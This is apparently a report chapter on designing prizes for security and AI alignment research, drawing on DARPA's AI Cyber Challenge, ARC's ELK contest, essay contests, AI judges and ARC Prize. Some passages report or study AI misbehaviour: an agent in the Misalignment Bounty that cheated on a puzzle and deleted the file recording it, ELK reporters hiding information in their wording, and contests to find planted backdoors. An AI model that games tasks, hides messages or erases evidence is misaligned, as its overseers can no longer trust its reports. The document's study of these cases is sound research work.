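If DARPA awarded all seven small-business prizes, $21 million of the $29.5 million went to teams before the final. This solved much of the financing problem that keeps poorer entrants out of a contest, because each finalist had $2 million to spend on a year of development, however it placed in the final. DARPA therefore paid $2 million each to four finalists that won nothing for their performance in the final, but it received their systems too.

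Each finalist had $100,000 of cloud computing for development. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their models. In the scored round, a team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models, and anything it submitted after going over either limit earned no points.

DARPA spent a long time testing the contest. It published a draft scoring rule for comment (DARPA, 2023), and the organisers revised the semifinal rules in response. Before the final, they held internal rehearsals from January to March 2025 and then three unscored rounds with the teams. The first unscored round had only two challenges and allowed each team $20,000 for computing and $10,000 for model use, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Zhang and colleagues credit the rehearsals with exposing problems that would otherwise have caused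 failures in the final.

### How many flaws the systems found

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws in the final and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average per patch. A year earlier, the semifinal teams had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, taking about two hours per patch. The challenges were different and the commercial models had improved in between, so the progress can't all be attributed to the prize.

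DARPA's documents give different counts of the flaws planted in the final. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that programme manager Andrew Carney used to announce the results, gives 70, of which the systems found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the count to 63, following a review by the contest's administrator. The lower count raised the shares to 86% and 68%, although the systems had not found any more flaws.

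DARPA doesn't say which seven flaws it removed. They probably came from five challenges that had no harness and didn't count towards the score. Carney's slides list 53 challenges from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues list 48 scored challenges from 24 projects, containing 63 flaws. Adding the five unscored challenges gives the totals on the slides. DARPA also says in its article that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but they identified 54 and patched 43, which is 80%. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws.

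Counting the real flaws was harder. DARPA first reported 18, with patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues list 25, and Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that security engineers eventually reproduced 27. Even a reproducible crash wasn't always a security problem. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a file, so they don't treat such errors as flaws. Of the 15 real Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list, 14 involved a program running out of some kind of memory. A contest that accepts crashes as proof will attract many such findings, and someone will still have to decide which ones matter.

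### What a result cost

The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models in the scored round, $82,000 of it on models. DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per successful task. Carney's slides define a success as any correct crash, patch, verdict or link, so fixing one flaw could involve several successes.

DARPA's average also probably includes well over a thousand duplicate crashes that earned no points. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after excluding duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw.

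The cost of each distinct flaw fixed is a more useful figure for a funder. The seven teams together spent about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, partly because several teams often fixed the same one. Trail of Bits, the New York security company that came second, spent $39,600. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19, which works out at about $2,100 per patch. This is still cheap, but it's nearly 14 times DARPA's figure, and it excludes the salaries of the people who built the system. DARPA spent about 80 times as much on prizes as the teams spent on computing in the final.

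Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits. The winner, Team Atlanta, used the largest share of both kinds of credits, at 87% for computing and 59% for models.

### What decided the ranking

| Team | Score | Patches that counted as accurate | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 32% | $31,800 |
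| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 33% | $7,800 |

Team Atlanta's system won largely because it kept running. The organisers released challenges in seven batches, and Zhang and colleagues found that most of Team Atlanta's lead came from the later ones. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third batch, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70 points for finding flaws, against Team Atlanta's 80, but only 14 for patches because of a bug in its submission software. Other systems ran out of disk space while building Wireshark, or threw away a valid crash because it happened only on the second attempt.

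Finding many of the flaws didn't require advanced AI. Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. Under laboratory conditions, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two simple patching agents, given the crashing inputs, fixed 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The finalists' systems, which used more advanced methods, found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, often by working out what kind of file or message a program expected.

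DARPA reasonably rewarded reliability, since it wanted tools that people could use. But a funder trying to find the best research method could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the scores. A good method in a system that crashed on the second day would look worse than an ordinary method that ran all week. Each system also ran only once in the scored round, so an unlucky crash could cost a team millions of dollars. A funder could reduce the role of luck by running every system several times, or by letting teams restart a crashed system for a fixed penalty.

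The penalty for inaccurate submissions decided second place. Theori led Trail of Bits by about seven points before the penalty, but lost 16 and finished about nine behind, a difference of $1.5 million in prize money. The penalty was still mild enough that FuzzingBrain, with only 23% of its patches counted as accurate, finished fourth, ahead of Shellphish, whose patches were all accurate. A maintainer would probably have preferred Shellphish's patches, because about three in four of FuzzingBrain's were wrong or redundant. A funder whose users have to check every result by hand should penalise errors much more heavily.

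### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also had two people read the simple agents' patches that had passed all the automatic checks. They found that 20 of one agent's 53 patches were wrong, as were 26 of the other's 57. Some prevented the crash without correcting the mistake that caused it, for example by setting an arbitrary limit on how many times a loop could run. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The agents' model use cost $341 in total, while checking the patches took two person-weeks.

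DARPA's test was stricter because it used every team's crashing inputs, and the organisers planned to review the patches afterwards. Some of the 43 patches could still be wrong in ways that no test covered. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, which found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing all automatic checks. A contest that relies entirely on such checks will pay for many bad fixes, so its organisers should have experts read at least a random sample of patches before awarding the main prizes.

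Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests test whether patches preserve the software's intended behaviour, and that organisers enter simple systems of their own to show how much each team's extra work achieved. The organisers' logs were good enough for scoring but often too incomplete to explain why a system had failed, so Zhang and colleagues recommend designing logs for later research from the start. They also suggest separate tracks for systems with small budgets and for models with downloadable weights. Only one finalist used a model it had trained further itself, because commercial models were a safer choice.

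### From the contest to real software

Teams could accept prize money or compete in the final only if they committed to releasing their systems as open-source software by 2025 (Openwall, 2024). Four finalists released theirs on the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. The published systems were still not easy to use because, as Diecks explains, many depended on the contest's own computing setup. Team Atlanta's university group later built OSS-CRS, a framework that lets people run such systems elsewhere and combine several of them. The framework moved in 2026 to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that had advised the contest.

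DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on real software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each finalist could earn up to $200,000, and at most $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they worked with each project's maintainers. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000 and kept the rest.

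The payments average $10,000 per flaw, about five times what Trail of Bits spent on computing for each patch in the final. The higher price makes sense because a team had to choose a project, confirm that a flaw was real and persuade busy maintainers to deal with it. The caps also gave teams a reason to work on many projects instead of collecting dozens of minor flaws from one.

Some teams kept working on their systems after the contest. FuzzingBrain reports 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Those confirmations are better evidence of the system's value than its fourth place in the contest. The teams first had to change their systems to produce reports that people could read, because the contest had only required data for a scoring program.

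Companies that run critical infrastructure, which the contest was largely meant to protect, have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use them. The contest paid for building the systems and the follow-on prizes paid only for fixing software, so neither gave these companies a reason to change how they work.

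It's hard to tell how much of this work would have happened without DARPA. By 2026, general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could also find serious flaws. The finalists, who have an interest in the comparison, say their own systems are much cheaper to run.

### What would carry over to AI safety

The contest's structure could work well for finding and removing hidden behaviours that organisers plant in AI models. Each entrant would submit a prompt that reliably triggers the planted behaviour, rather than a crashing input, and a repaired copy of the model, rather than a patch. The organisers could then try every entrant's prompts on every repaired model, and run ordinary tests to check that the repairs hadn't made the models less useful. As in DARPA's final, a repair that blocked only one prompt would fail when a rival found another. The organisers could award most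 of the points for repairs, since a company that learns of a fault still has to remove it.

The staged prizes, model credits and unscored rehearsals don't depend on the subject either. A safety funder with $3 million could pay $200,000 to each of five semifinalists, spend $1.5 million on the final and keep $500,000 to pay for faults that the winning tools find in models people use. The reward for speed is less useful. Software defenders are racing against attackers, but a company auditing a model before release may have weeks, and would often do better with a slower tool that makes fewer mistakes.

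Faults that nobody planted are harder to judge in a model than in a program. A program that crashes has plainly gone wrong, and anyone can confirm it by running the same input again. When a model gives a strange answer, rerunning the prompt confirms only that the behaviour is repeatable, not that it is a fault, as Kruger's false triggers in the Jane Street puzzle showed. DARPA could award points for unplanted flaws under the same rule as planted ones, but a safety funder would need expert judges for the unplanted ones.

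Repairs to a language model are also harder to check than software patches. Open-source projects usually come with tests of what the software should do, and a programmer can read a patch line by line. Nobody has a complete set of tests for how a language model should behave, and a repair changes millions or billions of numbers in the model. The repair may have removed the planted behaviour, or it may have only suppressed it on prompts like those in the contest. If more than a third of an agent's software patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, a safety funder should expect at least as high a rate of bad repairs, with fewer ways to catch them.

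DARPA's follow-on prizes also relied on the software being open. The teams could download the code, test it and offer a patch without asking anyone, and the maintainers could confirm that the flaw was real. Outsiders can't do the same with a model whose developer keeps its weights private. Before offering $10,000 for each real fault, a safety funder would therefore need developers to agree to give entrants access, investigate the reported faults and say publicly whether they fixed them.

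## Judging conceptual work that has no known right answer

Conceptual work on alignment often has no ground truth, meaning no known correct answer to compare an entry with. An organiser can confirm a software flaw by running the crashing input again, but cannot check an argument about alignment that way. For example, some researchers expect that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest as it becomes more capable, because staying honest takes only small adjustments. Testing this properly would require the more capable models, and by then it would be too late for the argument to be useful as a warning or reassurance.

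Experts disagree, so they can't simply supply the missing answer. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran an essay contest on AI risk in which the judges' estimates of one probability ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A panel that picks the most convincing of 100 essays will also favour not only sound arguments but ones whose mistakes are hard to see. Expert judgement is the last resort for checking a safety output, but a funder can still choose what to ask the experts and when.

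### A panel that looks for counterexamples

Most panels score entries against stated criteria. For example, Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, which opened in November 2026, offers a $20,000 first prize for research on how AI systems treat one another. Its judges assess originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity and relevance. They read entries without the authors' names and don't score work by their own students, recent co-authors or close collaborators. These rules reduce favouritism, but they don't prevent a judge from being persuaded by a bad argument.

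The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, used a more demanding test in its early 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences while people watch through cameras, which a robber or the AI itself might tamper with. People want the AI to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

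ARC imagined a system with two parts, a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show and a reporter that answers questions. An honest reporter translates the predictor's internal information into answers. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both earn the same reward in training, since they disagree only when somebody has made the video misleading.

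Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest reporter. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC had published a list of counterexamples, imagined situations in which earlier methods would fail. A proposal earned between $5,000 and $50,000 if it survived the whole list, so that ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post a new counterexample, and later entries had to survive that one too.

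Some entrants wanted to reward the reporter for varying its answers, because the human simulator says the same thing whether the diamond is safe or somebody has hacked the camera. But a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best of these entries received only $1,000 honourable mentions. Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that helped a second AI with some task. ARC thought a reporter could almost always cheat by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words, so it again gave only honourable mentions. Entrants who blocked that trick, for instance by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers, won prizes. ARC could defeat their proposals only by imagining a reporter that hid its message in invented details, such as what was happening on the dark side of the Moon, and it regarded this as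 a substantial extra assumption.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, at a total cost of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem or won the $50,000 prize. ARC had a counterexample or a serious objection to every main family of proposals, so a prize meant only that an idea had survived the known attacks.

Judges who disagree about whether an idea is promising may still agree that a particular counterexample defeats it, and entrants can test their ideas against the listed counterexamples before submitting. ARC still often had to use its discretion. Some proposals failed for a reason that was similar in structure to a listed counterexample but technically different, and it was unclear whether they deserved a prize. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest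 and said it had no time to correct mistakes. Most entries explored ideas ARC had already considered, but this mattered less because ARC also wanted to pay people for learning the problem.

The method suits proposals that are supposed to work in every possible case, because one counterexample refutes them. It is much less useful for judging a claim that something is likely.

### Paying for changed minds

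Open Philanthropy's contest had two questions. The first was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Judges based 67% of an essay's mark on its effect on their beliefs and 33% on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. A first panel removed entries that weren't made in good faith, and the judges then chose at least 24 finalists. Six winners shared $225,000.

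Rewarding essays that change the judges' minds makes sense for a large funder, because its beliefs about AI determine where the rest of its money goes. Judges can also apply this criterion easily, since each of them knows whether an essay changed their mind. But the new belief isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a judge lowers an estimate from 20% to 10% after reading one essay, then returns to 20% after reading a rebuttal. A funder that rewarded both changes would have paid for two essays that together left the estimate unchanged. It could instead ask judges for their estimates before reading, straight afterwards and again six months later, when critics have had time to reply, and pay only for changes that last.

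The result also depends heavily on the choice of judges. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners from the 135 entries. Most of the winning essays argued that the risk was lower than many safety researchers believed, or that AGI was further away. One was titled "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". Some readers concluded that a major funder had become less worried, but the organisers said afterwards that the winners hadn't changed the judges' views much. If the organisers had published the judges' estimates from before and after the contest, readers could have seen how much those views changed.

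Schukraft said the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI came from outside the contest. It was the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which won the separate $75,000 award, 50% more than either first prize. A funder that wants to be corrected should therefore keep some money for work that isn't submitted to its contest.

### Waiting to see what lasts

Retroactive prizes let judges see what happened to an idea before they pay for it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, runs a small fund for work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that helps people correct it and stay in control of it. Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in awards on 30 September in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, after giving out $27,000 in July. The money went to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals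 that accept updates, which Harms thought was perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though not a huge leap.

Researchers don't have to apply to the Corrigibility Research Fund, because Harms looks for good work and invites suggestions. The same work can win again in later years, so an idea that looks better with time can earn more (*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, 2026). Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and can't give awards to anyone there.

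Harms acknowledges that the awards were more improvised than intended and reflected one person's view. Harms deliberately passed over several of the field's best-known thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, to support people who weren't yet established. That is a reasonable use of a small budget, but it makes the size of an award a poor guide to the quality of the work. Much of the work was also recent, so Harms judged it with only slightly more hindsight than an ordinary contest would allow.

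The proposal beneath Delaney's post goes much further. Ten successive juries, one a year, would each award $10 million for the same year's work. If the scheme covered work done in years 1 to 10, payments would begin in year 2, peak at $100 million in year 11, when ten juries would report, and end in year 20. An argument that impressed people in 2027 but was refuted in 2030 could win money only from the early juries. The funder would also learn how often early juries agreed with later ones, which nobody knows for alignment research.

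The drawback is that researchers have to wait. A team that discounts future money at 15% a year (dividing by 1.15 for each year) would value $10 million in ten years at about $2.5 million today. Even a team certain to win from all ten juries would value the $100 million at only about $50 million. Delaney notes that the funder's investments can grow in the meantime, but a commenter replies that this helps only if the funder expects a higher return than the researchers do. The proposal's author thinks everything depends on choosing the juries and getting them to explain what they would reward, but jurors for 2037 can hardly explain that in much detail now.

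### Scoring judges against one another

So far the judges have had no financial reason to read carefully or report honestly. A funder can't check their verdicts against a known answer, but it can compare them with one another. But paying judges simply to agree is a mistake. Suppose one essay in ten is sound, and a careful judge assesses any essay correctly 80% of the time. When a judge thinks an essay is sound, there is still about a 62% chance that a second judge will reject it, because most essays are unsound. A judge who is paid to agree will therefore reject it too.

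Peer prediction is a way round this. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The organiser converts each judge's verdict into a forecast, *f*, of the chance that a second judge will accept the essay. In this example, *f* is 38% if the first judge accepts and 22% if the first judge rejects. The organiser then pays

$1,000 × (1 − (*x* − *f*)²),

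where *x* is 1 if the second judge accepts the essay and 0 otherwise. If the second judge is honest, a judge who thinks the essay is sound expects $763 for accepting it and $735 for rejecting it. Honesty pays better, even though the second judge will probably disagree.

The $28 difference is a weak incentive. A bigger problem is that two judges who reject every essay unread would each earn $953 per essay, while honest judges average $813. The organiser also has to know in advance how many essays are sound and how often judges make mistakes.

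Dražen Prelec removed that last requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer, and the highest scores go to answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% of judges accept an essay when the group expected 20%, accepting it scores well despite being the minority view. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used this rule in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists and tied charity donations to the scores. Among psychologists given this incentive, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without it.

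Those psychologists already knew the answer and needed a reason to reveal it. A judge has to work to form an opinion of an essay, and may share a mistake with every other honest judge. Prelec's rule also needs many respondents, and few safety prizes could recruit 50 qualified judges. Xi Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that peer prediction can't prevent judges from coordinating on an easily observed signal, such as a famous author's name in an essay contest, instead of doing the work. They found it better to check a random share of the verdicts against a trusted evaluator and pay a flat fee for the rest. A safety funder could have a senior researcher also judge one essay in ten, which would catch careless judges but not mistakes that the senior researcher shares.

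### AI models as judges

AI models can read far more entries than people can, and some organisers already use them. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Entrants supplied a prompt and a software environment, and the organisers ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment. An AI judge looked through the logs for genuine misalignment. People then reviewed the examples and awarded prizes of $250 to $1,000 to nine of the 295 entries. In the winning entry, an agent that was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand wrote a program to do it, then deleted the file that recorded its cheating.

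The log shows what the agent did, but not whether the example is a good one. The eight criteria included "viral potential", a clear threat and misbehaviour that arose without a contrived prompt. But one $500 winner relied on a scripted second agent that kept pleading for release, so the judges must have applied the last criterion loosely. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria.

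For purely conceptual work, the best evidence comes from the LMCA dataset. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* explains that it is easier to judge an argument in context than to judge a conclusion. Experts were therefore asked to rate critiques of a stated position against seven criteria, such as how strong a critique is and whether it addresses something central. The version Anthropic describes has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques. Where at least two people rated a critique, they agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them.

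A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI reports that the dataset's creators put the ceiling at about 85, because the experts' own ratings vary. Even a model at that ceiling would account for only about 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85²). The score also measures agreement with a small group of experts, who could share the same mistakes. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model on these ratings. A funder who used such a judge would largely be applying Cooper's standards to every entry, which may be better than using five tired reviewers but wouldn't provide independent opinions.

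*How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* compares Harms's verdicts with Claude's on 93 grant applications, which are plans rather than finished work. Each application went to a separate copy of Claude, along with a draft of Harms's views on how to judge. The two gave the same verdict 73% of the time, though Claude could sometimes see Harms's email replies to the applicants. Harms had rejected about 75% of the applications, so, as Harms points out, rejecting all of them would have matched those verdicts more often than Claude did.

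Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in about a fifth of cases. After a second look, Harms sided with Claude in most of these. However, Claude gave too much credit to applicants whose software passed the tests they said it passed, but false claims about test results weren't the kind of fraud that worried Harms. Claude also missed signs of AI-written text and accepted two academics' references to Harms's work that Harms considered superficial flattery. So Claude was useful for making an expert look again, but it would have been risky as the only judge.

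Earlier studies found other biases. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that AI judges could favour longer answers and answers in a particular position. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that models tended to prefer their own writing. The models in those studies are now old, but organisers can easily check for the same biases by reversing the order of the entries, padding a few of them and using models from several companies as judges. The last precaution matters most when entrants write with AI, because an entrant could otherwise gain an advantage by using the same model as the judge.

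### Judges' tastes and judges' time

Harms's flatterers bear out Delaney's worry that entrants will write for the judges' tastes. Open Philanthropy kept its panel anonymous so that nobody could tailor an entry to one person's beliefs. But it also published the range of the judges' estimates and named four researchers whose work broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants could still tailor their work to the panel as a whole. Harms accepts that publishing detailed opinions makes flattery easier, but thinks the openness is worth it. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest entrants to learn what the funder cares about, which they need to know.

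A funder could further reduce judges' bias toward conclusions they already agree with by paying a critic to write the strongest possible attack on each finalist, letting the author reply, and asking the judges whether the attack succeeded. An essay would then have to withstand serious criticism even if the judges agreed with it. This approach borrows from ARC's counterexamples and from LMCA's finding that critiques are easier to rate than conclusions. It wouldn't remove bias, because judges may still go easy on a conclusion they like.

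Delaney also objects that judging may be a poor use of experts' time. The people best qualified to judge alignment research are usually the people best qualified to do it. If three judges had each read all 135 of Open Philanthropy's essays, at an hour per essay, they would have spent 405 hours in total, or about ten working weeks. One response is to pay judges, as the Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but pay doesn't increase the number of experts in the short run.

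Judging can be useful in itself. The Alignment Research Center published its counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions, so later researchers could see which ideas had failed and why. The Alignment Journal likewise publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. If a contest's judges produce only a list of winners, most of what they learned is lost. A funder who can't afford written reasons for every entry should at least publish them for the finalists.

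### Two payments, three years apart

A panel can pay authors quickly, but it is easily fooled. Waiting to see how the work holds up is slower but more reliable, and a funder can do both. Suppose a funder wants essays on how human oversight of AI agents might fail. A panel chooses the ten best and pays $10,000 for each. Three years later, a second panel pays another $60,000 for each essay whose main idea has been useful in practice or has withstood serious criticism.

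The rules need to define both conditions. They could count an essay as used if two organisations with no connection to the author state in writing what they changed because of it, such as an experiment or a monitoring system. Citations wouldn't be enough, because people also cite fashionable mistakes. An essay could meet the survival condition just because nobody read it, so the funder could hire three critics to spend 20 hours each on the essay and pay a $5,000 bonus for any objection that the second panel considers fatal.

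Suppose four of the ten essays are sound and the other six are persuasive but wrong. Suppose also that a sound essay has a 50% chance of earning the second payment and a wrong one has a 10% chance.

| | Four sound essays | Six wrong essays |
|---|---|---|
| First payments | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected number that pass after three years | 2 | 0.6 |
| Expected second payments | $120,000 | $36,000 |
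| Expected total | $160,000 | $96,000 |

About 63% of the prize money goes to sound essays, compared with 40% if the first panel had awarded all of it. A sound essay wins $40,000 in total on average and a wrong one $16,000, so careful authors have more reason to enter. If wrong essays passed the second test as often as sound ones, the three-year wait would not increase the share of the money going to sound essays.

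Paying critics $100 an hour for 600 hours would add $60,000 to the cost, plus any bonuses. The funder could save some of this by hiring critics only for essays that hadn't already qualified through use. It should also let essays that the first panel rejected compete for the second payment if their authors published them, because the panel could reject good essays as well as accept bad ones.

Authors have to believe the money will still be there for the second payment. Harms's fund can't guarantee it will exist in later years, and Delaney advises holding prize money in an institution with very little risk of bankruptcy. The funder could put $300,000 in a separate account at the start, enough for five second payments. If more than five essays qualified, which the assumed chances put at about 1%, the winners would share the money equally.

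Cambridge Digital Minds offers a different kind of second stage. Entrants can submit a short plan for further work and may receive roughly $10,000 to $300,000 to carry it out, whether or not they win a prize. This helps authors who need money to develop an idea and can't wait three years for it. But it is push funding, and the funder again has to judge the idea before anyone has tested it.

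## Setting entry rules: compute, open release and eligibility

After choosing how to judge entries, a funder must decide who may enter, how much computing power entrants may use, and what winners must release openly. The right rules depend on the funder's goals. For example, rules that attract unknown researchers can keep out the companies most likely to solve the problem.

The best recent evidence comes from two contests in AI reasoning. ARC Prize is an annual contest based on puzzles that the researcher François Chollet devised, and it offered $2 million in 2026. One track, ARC-AGI-2, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Another, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal, and a third rewards papers. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets launched in 2023 to encourage publicly shared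 models for mathematical reasoning. Neither contest is about safety, but a safety funder has to make the same choices about entry rules.

### Limits on computing power

Without a limit on compute, entrants can often buy a better chance of winning. Suppose each attempt at a proof costs $100 of agents' time and has a 1% chance of success. An entrant with $1,000 can make ten attempts and has about a 10% chance of finding the proof, while an entrant with $50,000 can make 500 and has about a 99% chance. This may not matter to a funder who only wants the proof, but it should matter to one looking for new people, because the poorer entrant has little reason to take part even if its method is just as good.

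ARC and AIMO therefore test entries on fixed hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that in 2026 an ARC-AGI-2 entry had 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 processors, and an ARC-AGI-3 entry had nine hours on one larger processor. In AIMO's third round, entries had five hours on a single H100 processor to answer 50 problems. Entries run without internet access, so they can't call a commercial model or send the hidden problems to anyone.

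A compute limit also keeps the organisers' costs down. ARC Prize valued the computing allowance for one entry in 2025 at about $50. In 2026 the two coding tracks received 98,208 entries. If each had used $50 of computing, the bill would have been $4.9 million, about five times the prize money ARC paid out.

The drawback is that entrants may put their effort into working around the limit. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested 23 changes to an AIMO system built on an open model from OpenAI, and none reliably improved its average score of 39.3 out of 50. Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family cut the average to 31. Nitarach advises entrants to use the largest model that fits and resubmit it in the hope of a lucky run, since the unchanged system scored anywhere from 34 to 42. This strategy may be the best way to win, but it produces little new knowledge.

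Frieder's team also worked hard to make an open model with 176 billion parameters fit. It removed parts of the model, compressed much of the rest to three bits per number and rewrote some of the software that managed the model's memory. These techniques are much less useful to a frontier lab with thousands of processors.

Even so, entries that ran under the contest's hardware limit did surprisingly well in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. The table compares the best of these hardware-limited entries on ARC-AGI-3 with commercial models that ran without the limit. An adapter is software from a model's developer that lets the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

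| System | ARC's standard software | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa Labs' contest entry (one processor, offline) | 72.56%, using its own software | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the contest entry used about $18 of computing. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, cost $26,000 to test in September and scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison favors the contest entry, because its makers designed it for these games and the $18 leaves out development. Still, a tight compute limit doesn't necessarily lead to weak results. Much of the credit belongs to the companies that released better open models during the year, which they would probably have done without the prize.

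The gap between the last two columns matters for any contest that admits commercial models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, whose score tripled when it could keep its past reasoning and condense older material. Organisers therefore have to decide whether entrants may supply their own software, because that decision can affect the ranking more than the choice of model.

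The compute limit for a safety tool should match what a user would spend. A monitor that checks every action of every AI agent has to be cheap, so a tight limit tests something its users care about. A company auditing a new model before release can easily afford $26,000, and a $50 limit would exclude methods it would use. Some audits wouldn't be possible on AIMO's hardware. Each large model in the Jane Street puzzle took up around 600 gigabytes, while AIMO's processor has 80 gigabytes of memory.

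Organisers can enforce compute limits only on what they run themselves. They can't tell how much a team spent on training a model elsewhere, or how many agents it used to find a proof, but they can ask entrants to report these figures. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), NVIDIA's account of its mathematics system, gives the computing hours and the amount of text the system generated in competition. From reports like this, a safety funder could tell whether an entry won through a better idea or a bigger budget, though it would have to take the figures largely on trust.

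A spending limit is more flexible than a hardware limit. In a 2025 trial contest, ARC Prize admitted entries that used commercial models if reproducing their results cost less than $1,000, while other entries had eight hours on a single gaming processor. The dollar limit lets in stronger models, but the hidden tests then pass through another company's computers. That company can also change its prices or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the result.

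### What winners must publish, and when

To be eligible for a prize, ARC entrants must release all the code and methods they wrote under a licence such as CC0, which gives up the author's copyright, or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse the code without credit. Components written by others need only an open-source licence that allows public sharing. For its first progress prize, AIMO also asked for the data and the model's parameters, according to XTX Markets.

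Data and parameters are worth asking for, because nobody can run a trained monitor without its parameters, and researchers can't easily tell why it fails on a new kind of sabotage if they don't have the data. The CC0 licence doesn't cover patents, so a company might hesitate to build a winning tool released under it into its product. Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, may suit a safety tool better because it includes permission to use the contributors' relevant patents.

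In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest that goes further, allowing only three families of base model whose makers have opened up the training process as well as the parameters. A safety funder might want this rule for research into how bad behaviour arises, because researchers can trace the behaviour back to the training data. The rule would exclude better models for little benefit if the goal were a tool that only has to work.

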